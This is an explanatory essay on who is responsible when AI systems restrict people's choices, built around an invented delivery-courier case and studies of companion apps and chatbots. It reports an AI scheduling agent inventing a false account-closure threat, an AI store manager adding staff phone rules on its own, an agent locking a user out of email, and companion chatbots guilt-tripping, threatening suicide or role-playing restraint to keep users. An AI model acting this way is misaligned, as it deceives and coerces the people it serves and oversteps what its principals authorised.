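# Agency and responsibility when AI systems constrain human choices

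## The question and the distinctions it needs

Constraints imposed by AI systems raise problems of agency and responsibility in moral philosophy, political philosophy and law. These problems concern who, if anyone, restricts a person when an AI system blocks, penalises or distorts one of that person's options. A manager who dismisses a worker restricts him, and the dismissal is clearly the manager's act. A flooded road also limits where the worker can go, but the flood is nobody's act. Restrictions that come through an AI system do not fit neatly into either category.

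A constraint is anything that removes an option, makes it more burdensome or hides what the option is. Philosophers disagree about whether a constraint on freedom has to come from an agent. An interference is a constraint that an agent places on someone's choice by removing, replacing or misrepresenting an option, or by credibly threatening to. Much of the dispute about AI is over whether a given constraint is also an interference, and if so, whose.

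Lawmakers have acted before philosophers have settled the question. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, bans firing by algorithm. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) puts the number of gig workers in the Union at about 43 million.

### The courier

An invented case helps distinguish the problems. A courier earns his living through a delivery app. The app offers him orders, he accepts or declines them, and the company that runs the app pays him for each delivery.

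In version 1, managers at the company write a rule under which the app suspends any account whose customer rating falls below a set figure. The courier's rating falls below that figure, and the app suspends him based only on a comparison of the two numbers.

In version 2 the company uses a learned system, which is software that gets its decision rule from past records instead of from a programmer. Engineers train it to reduce late deliveries. It suspends couriers whose phones often lose signal in the evening, because lost signal was correlated with lateness in the records. The courier works in a district of tower blocks with bad reception. Nobody at the company chose this criterion or knows about it.

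In version 3 the company hands its scheduling to a language-model agent, a program that uses a text-producing model and can send messages and take other steps without a person approving each one. Its only instruction is to keep deliveries on time. On a short-staffed Friday the agent writes to the courier that his account will close unless he takes the evening shift, and he takes it. The company has no plan to close his account, and no one asked for the threat.

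A case in Canberra closely resembles Version 1. Uber Eats removed the courier Umair Ayyub from its platform in July 2025 because his satisfaction rating was below 85 per cent, although customers and merchants had rated only 7.2 per cent of deliveries. According to HRD's *Uber Eats ordered to reinstate driver as automated dismissal fails Fair Work*, Australia's Fair Work Commission found in April 2026 that no human took part in any decision up to and including the preliminary notice of deactivation. Reviewers then read his reply, but they could consider only five prescribed matters, which did not include his points about parking and apartment buildings.

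Version 3 is more speculative, though researchers do test for something like it. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) has 40 scenarios, five of them in logistics and industry, and words the instructions in two ways. One wording orders the agent to secure a result. The other only mentions a target with high stakes attached, so any cheating is the agent's own addition. The courier's false warning would belong under the second wording. The test design shows that researchers can set up and measure the difference between carrying out an order and improvising a deception, but it does not show that deployed agents threaten couriers.

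### The principal, the system, or no one

Who restricted the courier? One candidate is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI system operates. For version 1 this answer is compelling, since managers chose both the rule and the figure. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that when an ordinary machine does damage, we usually hold its operator responsible, or its manufacturer if, say, the brakes were badly fitted. A court in Bologna applied similar reasoning to Frank, Deliveroo's order-allocating algorithm. According to Marà in the magazine Social Europe, the judges treated the riders' subordination through a reputational ranking as management's "conscious choice".

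Another candidate is the system itself, especially in Version 3, where no human thought of the threat before the courier read it. This answer is literally true only if the system is an intentional agent, meaning something that acts on representations of how things are and on goals about how they should be. The name "language-model agent" does not settle whether it is one, because software engineers use "agent" in a less demanding sense in which, as *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes, matters of responsibility and rights do not arise. A moral agent is an intentional agent that can also have duties and be blamed for breaching them, so a system might be an intentional agent without being a moral one.

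The remaining possibility is that no one is responsible, which is a natural answer in version 2. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described cases in which "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them (quoted in *The Start Button Problem*, 2025). This is usually called a responsibility gap, meaning a harm that seems to call for blame although no one meets the conditions for it. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a different reason for expecting such gaps: in a network of many interacting agents, there may be no traceable causal connection between a decision and any particular human. That reason does not fit version 2, where the decision can easily be traced to the managers who approved the system and the engineers who trained it. But no one chose to suspend couriers for losing signal.

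Reports of a single event can disagree along these lines. Andon Labs, a company that runs experiments with AI-managed businesses, gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to open a shop in San Francisco and make a profit. In 2026 a shop worker lost their job after repeated lateness. The machine-written summary in OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026) says "The AI fired a human employee". The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* has a similar headline, but its body reports that Luna recommended parting ways and that people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Fortune (2026) reported that Andon Labs, not the AI, was the workers' formal employer. On those facts, the dismissal looks like the company's act, taken on Luna's advice.

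A smaller episode in the same shop is a better candidate for a restriction by the system. Luna monitors the staff through security cameras. According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, Luna itself added stricter phone rules to the employee handbook after it detected a worker on the phone during a slow hour. Andon Labs had given Luna the cameras, the handbook and the job of running the shop, so the principal still had a part in the restriction.

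### How a model comes to act on people, and for whom

An AI model is the trained network before anyone connects it to instructions, tools or users. It consists of many adjustable numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement, called an architecture. To train the model in version 2, engineers choose an objective, a score for how good the network's outputs are. The simplest choice would be how accurately it predicts late deliveries. A training procedure then feeds past records through the network, compares its predictions with what happened, adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the score, and repeats this many times. The trained model takes in data about a courier and estimates how likely he is to be late.

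A company can therefore end up with a criterion that nobody chose. People select the objective and the records, and the training procedure then fits the numbers to whatever patterns in the records raise the score, which may include lost phone signal. Engineers could look for such patterns afterwards, but training does not require it.

The estimate leads to a suspension only if someone connects the model to the accounts database, sets a threshold, and lets the software suspend accounts without human approval. An AI system is a model together with the software, instructions and tools through which it affects people. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, found that the terms "model" and "system" were often blurred, and drew much the same distinction in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*. Under the EU's AI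 Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model also needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

In version 3, the company builds on a language model, which on its own produces only text. The company adds standing instructions ("keep deliveries on time"), gives the program access to the shift schedule and some memory of earlier exchanges, and connects a messaging tool that sends the model's text to a courier when it is in a certain format. The false sentence was a threat only because this tool delivered it with the company's name at the top of the message.

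The distinction between model and system matters because different people often develop each. Sun and colleagues cite a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court faulted the application's developer, not the underlying model, because it found that components added at the system level had led the model to produce the material.

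The possible principals therefore include the developer that trains the model, the firm that deploys it inside a system, and the user who sets it a task. The AI Act distinguishes more roles, including provider, deployer, distributor and importer, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025) warns that one organisation can hold several at once. In the courier's case, the platform company is the clearest principal, and a shift manager who types in the goal is a user acting for that company. An outside developer is a principal if it runs the system for its own purposes. If it merely sold the model, it is not a principal, because it contributed to what happened but the system did not operate on its behalf. The courier also uses the app, but he is not a principal of the system that suspends him.

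Some writers would assign most of the responsibility to the user who delegates. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), which concerns hacking tools, draws an analogy to the law of principal and agent, under which a user who hands over authority remains responsible for the agent's foreseeable actions. A company that gives an agent a target and a messaging tool might well foresee some pressure on couriers, but it is much less obvious that anyone should have foreseen the lost-signal criterion.

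### Four questions in one

"Who restricted the courier?" can mean at least four things: what caused the restriction, whose act it was, who wronged him, and who should answer for it.

Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome, whether or not one deserves blame for it. Moral responsibility means being an apt target of praise, blame or a demand for justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* separates the two with examples. Young children cause things to happen but lack the capacities that would make blame appropriate. An adult who flips a switch and sets off an explosion, with no reason to expect one, has caused it but may not be to blame.

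Not every cause of a restriction is an act of restricting someone. A restaurant that prepares orders slowly helps make a courier late and so contributes to his suspension, but it has not suspended him. Restricting someone also does not necessarily wrong him. A company that suspends a courier for stealing food restricts him, but it breaches no duty to him if he did steal the food.

"Answering for" a restriction can mean deserving blame for it, or having the job of explaining it and putting things right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes responsibility as a duty, such as a lawyer's to her client, from accountability for what one has done. People often take on duties of repair for things that were not their fault.

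There is some evidence that people ordinarily distinguish at least between cause and blame. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked about 160 British and American participants to read a story in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts, and then rate the user and the AI from 0 to 100. The story had three versions.

| What the human decided | AI: cause | AI: blame | User: cause | User: blame |
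|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and means | 62 | 47 | 82 | 87 |
| Goal only | 80 | 74 | 51 | 50 |
| Neither | 78 | 73 | 48 | 49 |

When the user had ordered the hacking, participants assigned the AI a fair share of the causation but noticeably less of the blame. When the user had asked only for money, a set-up close to version 3, both ratings for the AI rose above the user's. In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that plans and a tool that executes. The user's causal rating in the goal-only story was then 25 instead of 51, although the user had given the same instruction. These ratings are reactions to short stories about bank theft and don't establish who is responsible. They do suggest that how a company describes its system could affect how much people blame the humans behind it.

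In version 1, the four questions have nearly the same answer, the company, which is probably why people usually ask only one. In version 2, the answers differ. The company bought its system from a supplier, whose engineers had noticed in testing that suspensions clustered in districts with poor reception but left this out of the documents they handed over. The company's managers asked sensible questions, received false reassurance and switched the system on.

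The suspension then has many causes, including the old records, the model's estimate, the bad reception and the managers' decision. It is plausibly the company's act, because it takes effect in the company's name, on accounts the company controls, through a system the company authorised to suspend people. Someone who thinks the act is no one's will reply that nobody at the company meant to suspend a courier for losing signal, and that reply needs serious consideration. The supplier wronged the courier by hiding what it knew. As for who should answer for the suspension, the supplier deserves the blame, but the company should reinstate the courier and make up his lost pay, since the supplier cannot reopen his account.

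If nothing had been concealed, and the supplier and the company had both tested carefully but missed the pattern, the causes would be the same and the act would still be as much the company's. But it would no longer be clear that anyone had wronged the courier or was to blame. He would still be out of work, and the company could still be asked to explain why.

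## How an AI system narrows a choice

A suspension and the false warning in version 3 both narrow the courier's choice. The suspension takes away his shifts, while the warning leads him to work on a Friday when he would rather have stayed at home, without changing what he can do.

### Four kinds of interference

In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), the political philosopher Philip Pettit treats a choice as a set of options that exclude one another, cover all the possibilities and are up to the person choosing. He divides interference into removal, replacement, misrepresentation and credible threats.

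Removing an option can involve force, or something like it, as when a platform closes an account. It can also involve agenda-setting, or controlling what comes up for decision. If a delivery app never shows a courier the best-paid orders, he can't accept them and may not know they exist.

An AI system usually replaces an option by attaching a drawback to it. Suppose a delivery app moves a courier down the queue whenever he declines an order. He can still decline, but only if he also waits longer for the next order.

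Misrepresentation covers deceiving a person about an option and manipulating how they perceive or understand it. It occurs in companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of such apps, reports that one of them, Paradot, described the companion users would get after paying as "smarter, more emotionally aware". The evaluators classed this as misrepresenting what the companion could do. Someone who pays because of that description has chosen an option that isn't what they thought it was.

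The agent in version 3 threatens the courier. Its message is also deceptive, because the company has no plan to close his account. He could stay at home and keep the account, but he thinks he can't. If the agent could close accounts and would have done so, the message would be a threat but not deceptive.

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen of them also shared excerpts from their chats. One companion threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The user could still leave, and a chatbot has no life to end, so the threat could only work by changing what the user believed about leaving. Chen and Hiniker recruited partly among people who had posted publicly about their companions, so their study shows that such messages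 occur but not how often.

Some philosophers dispute Pettit's list. As he notes, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer count only the removal of an option as interference, which would exclude the queue penalty. Philippe Van Parijs holds that interference need not be done knowingly, which would make it easier to call the lost-signal suspension in version 2 an interference.

### Acting on options and acting on reasoning

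Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn (2023), in *SHAPE*, cast a wider net. They collected reasons why influence of any kind might be unethical, and grouped them under secrecy, harm, agency, privacy and exogeneity (roughly, serving someone else's interests instead of those of the person influenced). On their account, influence can reduce a person's agency in five ways:

- it removes options;
- it attaches costs or offers to options, depending on what the person chooses;
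- it happens without the person's consent;
- it bypasses the person's reason;
- the person can't resist it.

Removal and conditional costs match the first two items on Pettit's list fairly well, but offers don't appear on it. Deception appears in SHAPE mainly under secrecy, while "bypassing reason" includes methods that need not involve a false statement about an option, such as repeating a claim until it feels true, burying relevant facts under irrelevant ones, or frightening people. Lack of consent and irresistibility are conditions that can make an influence worse, rather than changes to the options or to anyone's view of them. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues say that the five probably overlap and that losing some agency can be fine, as when someone follows a recipe.

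Coercion, manipulation, nudging and persuasion are easier to tell apart by what each one acts on. Coercion acts on the options, by removing the alternatives or attaching such bad consequences to them that none is acceptable. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues note that philosophers sometimes use "pressure" for any unwelcome consequence attached to a choice, including much milder ones.

Persuasion and manipulation both leave a person's options unchanged and act on his reasoning about them. An app that truthfully tells a courier that tips double on rainy Fridays is persuading him, because it gives him a reason he can check and weigh. An app that tells him every Friday that his fellow couriers are disappointed in him is manipulating him, at least if nobody has asked them what they think. Philosophers disagree over whether manipulation requires an intention to manipulate, and the answer affects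 how much of what software does counts as manipulation.

Nudging is harder to classify. A nudge changes how options are presented, for instance by preselecting one, but leaves them all available and easy to choose. SHAPE lists it among conditional costs because going against a nudge takes time or energy. If the app preselects "accept" for the Friday shift, the courier can decline with one tap, which is too little effort to explain why defaults have much effect. A preselected box presumably works mostly because people overlook it or take it as advice, and in that respect it acts on their reasoning.

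Designers can also nudge people against their own interests, using interface designs that researchers call dark patterns. *Playing Games with My Heart* reports 100 dark patterns in how companion apps laid out choices and 87 in how they released information. Every app evaluated had default settings that made users lose time, money or privacy, and hid that a feature required payment until the user had taken steps towards using it.

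### Refusals and the baseline problem

Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues count refusal as an explicit way of removing an option. But they describe removal as taking away options "previously available" to the person, and a refusal may not do that.

Suppose the courier asks a general-purpose chatbot to draft an appeal against his suspension, and it refuses because its developer has told it not to help with legal disputes. He can still write the appeal himself or ask a friend to help, just as he could an hour earlier. Compared with his position then, the chatbot has declined to add an option but hasn't removed one. Now suppose the same chatbot has drafted his official letters for two years, he writes poorly in the local language, and the refusal follows an update. Compared with last month, he has lost help he relied on.

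Robert Nozick's distinction between threats and offers depends on the same sort of comparison. A threat makes the consequences of not complying worse than they would otherwise have been, while an offer makes the consequences of complying better. The baseline for "otherwise" could be at least two things: what would have happened without the proposal, or what the person was entitled to. Niko Kolodny, whom Pettit is answering, uses the entitlement baseline when he holds that interference includes leaving someone's choice situation worse than they are entitled to.

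The two baselines can lead to different judgments about an assistant that refuses to help. Suppose the assistant will help with the appeal only if the courier agrees to share his location data. This is an offer if he had no claim on its help, but if the delivery company has promised every suspended courier free help with appeals, the assistant is threatening to withhold something he is owed.

The effect of a refusal also depends on whether there is another route. If a company accepts appeals only through its own chatbot, a refusal by the chatbot removes the option of appealing, whichever baseline one prefers, provided the courier had a right to appeal or could otherwise have done so. Partial refusals can have a similar effect. In the Uber Eats case, human reviewers could consider only five prescribed matters, which did not include Umair Ayyub's points about parking and apartment buildings.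 A chatbot that accepted only those five matters would let a courier in his position appeal but not give his reasons.

An agent that locks a user out of an account is an easier case. Suppose a user lets an agent sort her email, and the agent changes the password. She has lost an option by both baselines, because she could read her mail before and is entitled to read it. The agent then tells her that it will restore her access once she approves a paid upgrade. This looks like an offer only because the agent has already locked her out. If a party's own interference could serve as the baseline, anyone could turn a threat into an offer by carrying out part of it first. The baseline therefore has to exclude any restriction that the party making the proposal has already imposed.

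A lockout removes an option, but it isn't necessarily wrong. The agent may have been right to change the password if a stranger was trying to log in. If the user asked it on Monday to keep her out of her inbox until an exam on Thursday, it has still removed an option when she wants to get in on Wednesday night, though her earlier request bears on whether she has a complaint.

When ordinary chatbots refuse a request, most of the time they seem to be declining to add an option rather than removing one. A refusal removes an option when the person was entitled to the help, when the assistant is the only way to get something they could otherwise have had, or, more debatably, when they have come to rely on the assistant and have no substitute.

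### Measuring lost options

Economists have tried to say how much freedom a set of options provides. Pattanaik and Xu proposed three axioms in 1990 for ranking such sets:

- **Indifference between no-choice situations.** Any two sets with a single option each offer the same freedom of choice.
- **Strict monotonicity.** A set of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- **Independence.** Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

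The only ranking consistent with these axioms orders finite sets by the number of options they contain. For any four options a, b, c and d, {a} and {c} rank equally under the no-choice axiom. By independence, they still rank equally when b is added to each, so {a, b} ranks equally with {b, c}. Similarly, {b} ranks equally with {d}, and adding c to each shows that {b, c} ranks equally with {c, d}. Therefore {a, b} ranks equally with {c, d}, and the same steps work for any two pairs. Strict monotonicity places {a, b} above {a}. Adding c to both places {a, b, c} above {a, c}, and therefore above every other pair. Repeating these steps extends the result to finite sets of any size.

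The usual objection is that this ranking gives trivial options too much weight. On this ranking, a traveller who can take a train or a blue car has exactly as much freedom as one who can take a red car or a blue car. This result follows from the Independence axiom. The train alone and the red car alone rank equally, and the axiom treats a blue car as an equally large addition to both, although it adds almost nothing for someone who already has a red one.

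Pettit counts two ways of doing something as one option if no difference between them matters to the person or conventionally counts as mattering. His example is speaking out by letter or by email. Similarly, a red car and a blue car are a single option for anyone who doesn't care about colour. This helps with counting options, but not when they differ only slightly, and the count still ignores how much each option is worth. *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective* (2025) proposes a measure that combines how diverse the options are with how people value them. It argues that diversity is a better guide than quantity by contrasting a set that may contain infinitely many options with a set of only three.

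The courier's Friday shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose he has four options, and he values staying at home at 6, working the lunch shift at 5, riding for a rival app at 4 and working the evening shift at 3. A one-day suspension removes both of the company's shifts. The table also includes a variant in which the rival app lets him choose among four colours of bag. In the last row, the company really will close his account unless he works the evening shift, and losing the account lowers the value of each of the other three options by 4.

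| The courier's Friday | Options | Total value | Options, duplicates merged | Total value, duplicates merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 | 18 | 4 | 18 |
| One-day suspension | 2 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| One-day suspension, four bag colours | 5 | 22 | 2 | 10 |
| Genuine threat to close the account | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The bag colours make the suspended courier look freer than he was before the suspension, even when the measure weights options by value. Merging duplicate options corrects this. The threat, by contrast, leaves the number of options unchanged, yet he takes the evening shift because the threat has made it his best remaining option. Someone who counts only removed options could reply that the count misses the threat's effect because it covers a single day. Over a weekend, the threat removes every plan in which he stays at home on Friday and rides for the company on Saturday. This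 reply seems right, and it means that any count depends on how far ahead one looks.

However, none of the four columns can show a bluff, because a bluff works through what the courier believes and so does not appear in any measure of what he can do. In version 3, his real options are still worth 18 to him, but he acts as if they were worth 6.

A scheduling system adds a difficulty, because what one courier gets depends on what the others ask for. *Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2025) addresses this by defining a person's menu as the set of outcomes they could bring about by changing their own stated preferences while everyone else's stay the same. Suppose the app asks couriers to rank the shifts and then assigns the shifts. If a courier would get Friday evening whatever ranking he gave, his menu has one item and he has no freedom of choice over his shifts, even if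 he wanted Friday evening.

Basteck and Lojkine compare menus by inclusion, which requires no counting or weighting of options. One system gives a person at least as much freedom as another if her menu under it always contains her menu under the other. Many pairs of menus only overlap, however, and inclusion can't rank those. For systems in which nobody gains by misreporting what they want, and under a mild assumption about the range of possible preferences, they prove that one system gives a person more freedom in this sense if and only if it also serves her better across all the preferences that she and the others might have. So a courier can be content on a particular Friday without having had any choice, but a system that always shrinks his menu will serve him badly if his wishes change.

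### A simulated human with one live option

An AI system can also influence a person's values. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) describes a simulation in which a person repeatedly chooses among four actions with advice from an "intent-aligned" AI, meaning one that aims to do what its user wants. The adviser is truthful and only tries to recommend what the person values most.

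In the first simulation, the adviser only watched. The four actions paid 1, 4, 10 and 100 points, with chances of success of 100, 25, 10 and 1 per cent, so each was worth one point on average. The simulated person chose among them at random 10,000 times, while the adviser kept a running estimate of each action's value. Over ten runs, the adviser ranked the actions first 23, 28, 31 and 18 per cent of the time, respectively. The shares were uneven because rare large payoffs make the estimates fluctuate, and the adviser favours whichever action has the highest estimate at that moment.

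Next they let the value the person placed on each action drift at random, to represent the influence of the wider world. The person still chose all four actions at similar rates. Then they added an adviser that recommended the action it estimated to be most valuable and slightly raised that action's value. Each nudge was 1/200 the size of the random influence. By the end of the 10,000 steps, the person was choosing one action almost every time and was collecting more reward in total than without the adviser.

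A rough calculation helps explain how such small nudges could do this. Random pushes partly cancel, so 10,000 of them typically add up to a net drift of about 100 pushes. If 10,000 nudges all go in the same direction, they add up to 50 pushes, even though each is only 1/200 the size of a push. The adviser also keeps favouring options whose value it has already raised. An adviser that knew only the person's starting values still narrowed choices, but less. When Mitelut and colleagues put a hard limit on how far the adviser could shift an option's value, the spread of choices largely survived, a result they call trivial.

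All four actions stay available throughout, so a count of options would show no loss, and the adviser doesn't lie about any of them. The nearest match on Pettit's list is manipulating the person's understanding of an option, but the favoured action really does become more valuable in the simulation, so it isn't clear that the person misunderstands anything. Mitelut and colleagues nevertheless describe the outcome as a loss of options and call it catastrophic. A toy model is weak support for so strong a claim. The simulated person has no friends or memories, never gets bored, and has no way to notice the adviser's influence and resist it. The simulation does show that reward can rise while the range of choices collapses, so evidence that users are getting more of what they value can't by itself show that a system hasn't narrowed their choices.

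### Companion apps and the moment of leaving

The best experimental evidence on commercial systems concerns people trying to end a conversation. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether users say goodbye to chatbots, which signals to the app that they are about to leave. In three sets of real conversations, 11.5 to 23.2 per cent contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to contain one.

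The researchers then audited six companion apps, running 200 conversations on each. In each conversation, the language model GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. Two coders judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. Their definition included making the user feel guilty for leaving, tempting the user with something to stay for, and role-playing physical restraint.

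| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The headline figure of 37.4 per cent excludes Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and would be about 31 per cent if Flourish were included. Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressuring them to stay, but it differs from the other apps in too many ways to show which difference matters. The audit collected replies after only four exchanges with a simulated new user, so it also doesn't show how the apps treat people who have used them for months.

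To test whether the replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a purpose-built chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot responded with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies modelled on those in the audit. A prominent button for ending the conversation then appeared.

On average, people who got the neutral farewell sent 0.23 further messages and left after 16 seconds. The most effective reply, a hook ("before you go, I want to say one more thing"), drew 3.60 further messages and kept people for 98 seconds. A role-played grab of the arm, with the words "No, you're not going", drew 1.59 messages and kept them for 63 seconds. All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. In 250 conversations that continued past a manipulative reply, about three-quarters of the participants said again that they wanted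 to leave. Curiosity explained why people stayed after the hook, and anger accounted for some of the extra messages across all five replies. Measures of enjoyment did not explain why people stayed.

None of this counts as removal on Pettit's list, because the button worked the whole time and the restraint was make-believe. The hook isn't false either if the chatbot does have something more to say. It exploits curiosity to delay an exit the user has already chosen, which is closer to bypassing reason, in SHAPE's terms. The measured loss is small, a minute or so for most people, but an app can repeat the tactic at every goodbye.

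A follow-up experiment suggests why companies might keep using the hook. De Freitas and colleagues showed the replies to another 1,137 people and asked whether they would stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, the intention to quit averaged 46 after a neutral farewell, 74 after the grab and 43 after the hook. Participants rated the hook as more manipulative than the neutral farewell, but it didn't make them more inclined to quit. This fits earlier research cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026), in which users who recognised a manipulative design still reported that it influenced them. *AI Watchdog* also cites DarkBench, a set of tests that found dark patterns in roughly half of conversations across 14 language models, so the problem probably isn't confined to companion apps.

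### General-purpose assistants

With general assistants, the concern is mainly what users come to believe and how much they delegate. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Claude models screened and graded the conversations, and the researchers read no raw transcripts without permission.

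Sharma and colleagues mostly measured potential effects on users rather than actual ones. For instance, a conversation has severe "reality distortion potential" if the assistant confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information, whether or not the user believes it. This was the most common severe category, at 0.076 per cent of conversations. They calculate that at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software development.

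Signs of actual distortion were rarer. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief or acted on one. In 0.018 per cent, they had taken a step that didn't fit their values, typically sending a message the assistant had written, which they then regretted. The phrase "it wasn't me" recurs in the summaries. These rates amount to roughly 720 and 270 conversations in the sample. They are probably underestimates, because the method detects a problem only when the user reveals it in the same conversation. The grading was also fairly loose. The classifier came within one severity level of human graders over 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels.

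In most of the cases that Sharma and colleagues describe, users willingly ask for what the assistant gives them, such as a verdict on a partner or a script to send. Distorted beliefs most often arose when the assistant enthusiastically agreed with something the user already suspected. Such agreement can still misrepresent an option. Someone who leaves a partner because a chatbot has declared him a narcissist may have been wrong about what staying would involve. But Sharma and colleagues say explicitly that deference need not be disempowering. A courier who lets an assistant plan his route, for example, may be glad not to have to plan it himself.

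Two further findings suggest that ordinary market pressure won't correct this. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which developers use in training to score answers by how well people would like them. Choosing answers by its scores had little effect on the rate of disempowering replies. Among the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The cause might be new models, or a change in who leaves ratings or how much they disclose, but the data aren't enough to tell which.

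The study treats each conversation separately, so it would miss an influence that builds up over weeks. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that the danger lies in this gradual influence. A system that can only talk gains control as fast as its user stops second-guessing it, and its own answers affect how fast that happens. So even if a developer checks before launch that no single answer can do much harm, later conversations will change how much harm an answer can do.

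Other research is somewhat more reassuring. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified 244,959 chatbot conversations by who was in charge and found that the human led, with the AI assisting, in 72 per cent. The AI worked alone or with minimal human input in 18.2 per cent, and these conversations were concentrated in tasks such as producing documents. However, a user who leads a conversation can still come away with a false belief.

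In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Google, followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and home visits. Most participants felt that chatbots had made them more able to shape their lives. A business owner called Rhonda in the study credited her chatbot with helping her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult. She kept using it even after it failed to deliver an investor presentation it had repeatedly promised her. If her account is right, the chatbot helped her regain options that the cult had taken away. Some participants also worried about losing abilities, including a man who caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum.

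Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that people may feel more capable without being so. The ratings that Sharma and colleagues analysed give a reason for caution, because users who showed signs of having adopted a false belief rated their conversations more highly than average. By contrast, users who regretted sending a message the assistant had written tended to rate theirs badly.

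## Whether a constraint needs an agent behind it

We can count the options a courier has lost without knowing who took them away. But in most theories of negative freedom, which treat freedom as the absence of obstacles, whether an obstacle makes him unfree also depends on where it came from. If a manager closes his account, the courier is unfree to work. If a flood closes the road to the depot, most of these theories count him as merely unable to work, and no less free than before. The article *Gruesome Freedom* traces this distinction to two commitments the theories combine: that freedom is the absence of constraint, and that what people do to one another differs from what just happens to them.

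The label matters because calling someone unfree usually implies that somebody owes a justification. When rain limits a courier's choices, nobody owes him a justification for it, though someone may owe him help.

There are three main views of which obstacles make a person unfree. On the intention view, an agent must have meant to put the obstacle there. On the responsibility view, some agent must be morally responsible for it, whether or not anyone meant it. On the neutral view, the source doesn't matter, so a flood can make a person unfree just as a manager can.

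### The case for intention

Isaiah Berlin contrasted "deliberate interference" by other human beings with mere incapacity, and he borrowed Rousseau's remark that "the nature of things does not madden us, only ill will does". Brookes (2025), in *On Freedom and Constraints*, notes that Berlin is inconsistent, since elsewhere on the same page he seems to require only that the obstacle be other people's doing.

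Friedrich Hayek held the stricter view that an act restricts my freedom only if its purpose is to make me do or not do something, or to make me serve someone else's ends. Otherwise it affects my freedom no more than a natural disaster does. Hayek used this view to defend markets. He argued that millions of people buy and sell on purpose, but none of them intends the overall result, so a person left poor by it is not unfree. This argument would not cover a single monopolist who made that person poor.

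Patrick Day imagined an employer who locks his secretary in overnight because he forgot she was working late. In the morning he is mortified and offers to compensate her, and she forgives him. In a second version, he locks her in on purpose because he thinks she has been slacking, and she is furious and threatens to report him. Day took the difference in her reactions to show that only the second employer violates her right to liberty.

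A more technical argument starts from Berlin's observation that people shouldn't be able to become freer just by changing what they want. If they could, a prisoner would gain freedom by losing interest in the outside world. Many theorists therefore define freedom without reference to preferences. Dowding and van Hees argue that this also produces odd results, and that considering the intentions of whoever imposes the constraint might avoid them.

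Day's example is weak, because the secretary's anger seems to depend on how badly her employer treated her, and she couldn't leave the building on either night. Brookes adds that if the second employer had also apologised and she had forgiven him, Day would apparently have to say that he hadn't restricted her liberty. Matthew Kramer gives a clearer counterexample. Someone locks a room to trap one person, without knowing that another is inside. On the intention view, only the first person is unfree to leave, even though the same act locked both of them in.

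David Miller compares a law that forbids people to leave the country with one that requires them to repay the cost of their training before they leave. The legislators who passed the second law didn't foresee that people could repay the cost only by staying. Both laws have the same effect on someone who wants to emigrate, and Miller says he might be angrier with the incompetent legislators than with sincere but misguided ones.

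The intention view easily accounts for version 1 of the courier's case. The managers meant to exclude anyone whose rating fell below their cutoff. It doesn't matter that they had never heard of this courier, since a legislator can also restrict people she has never met.

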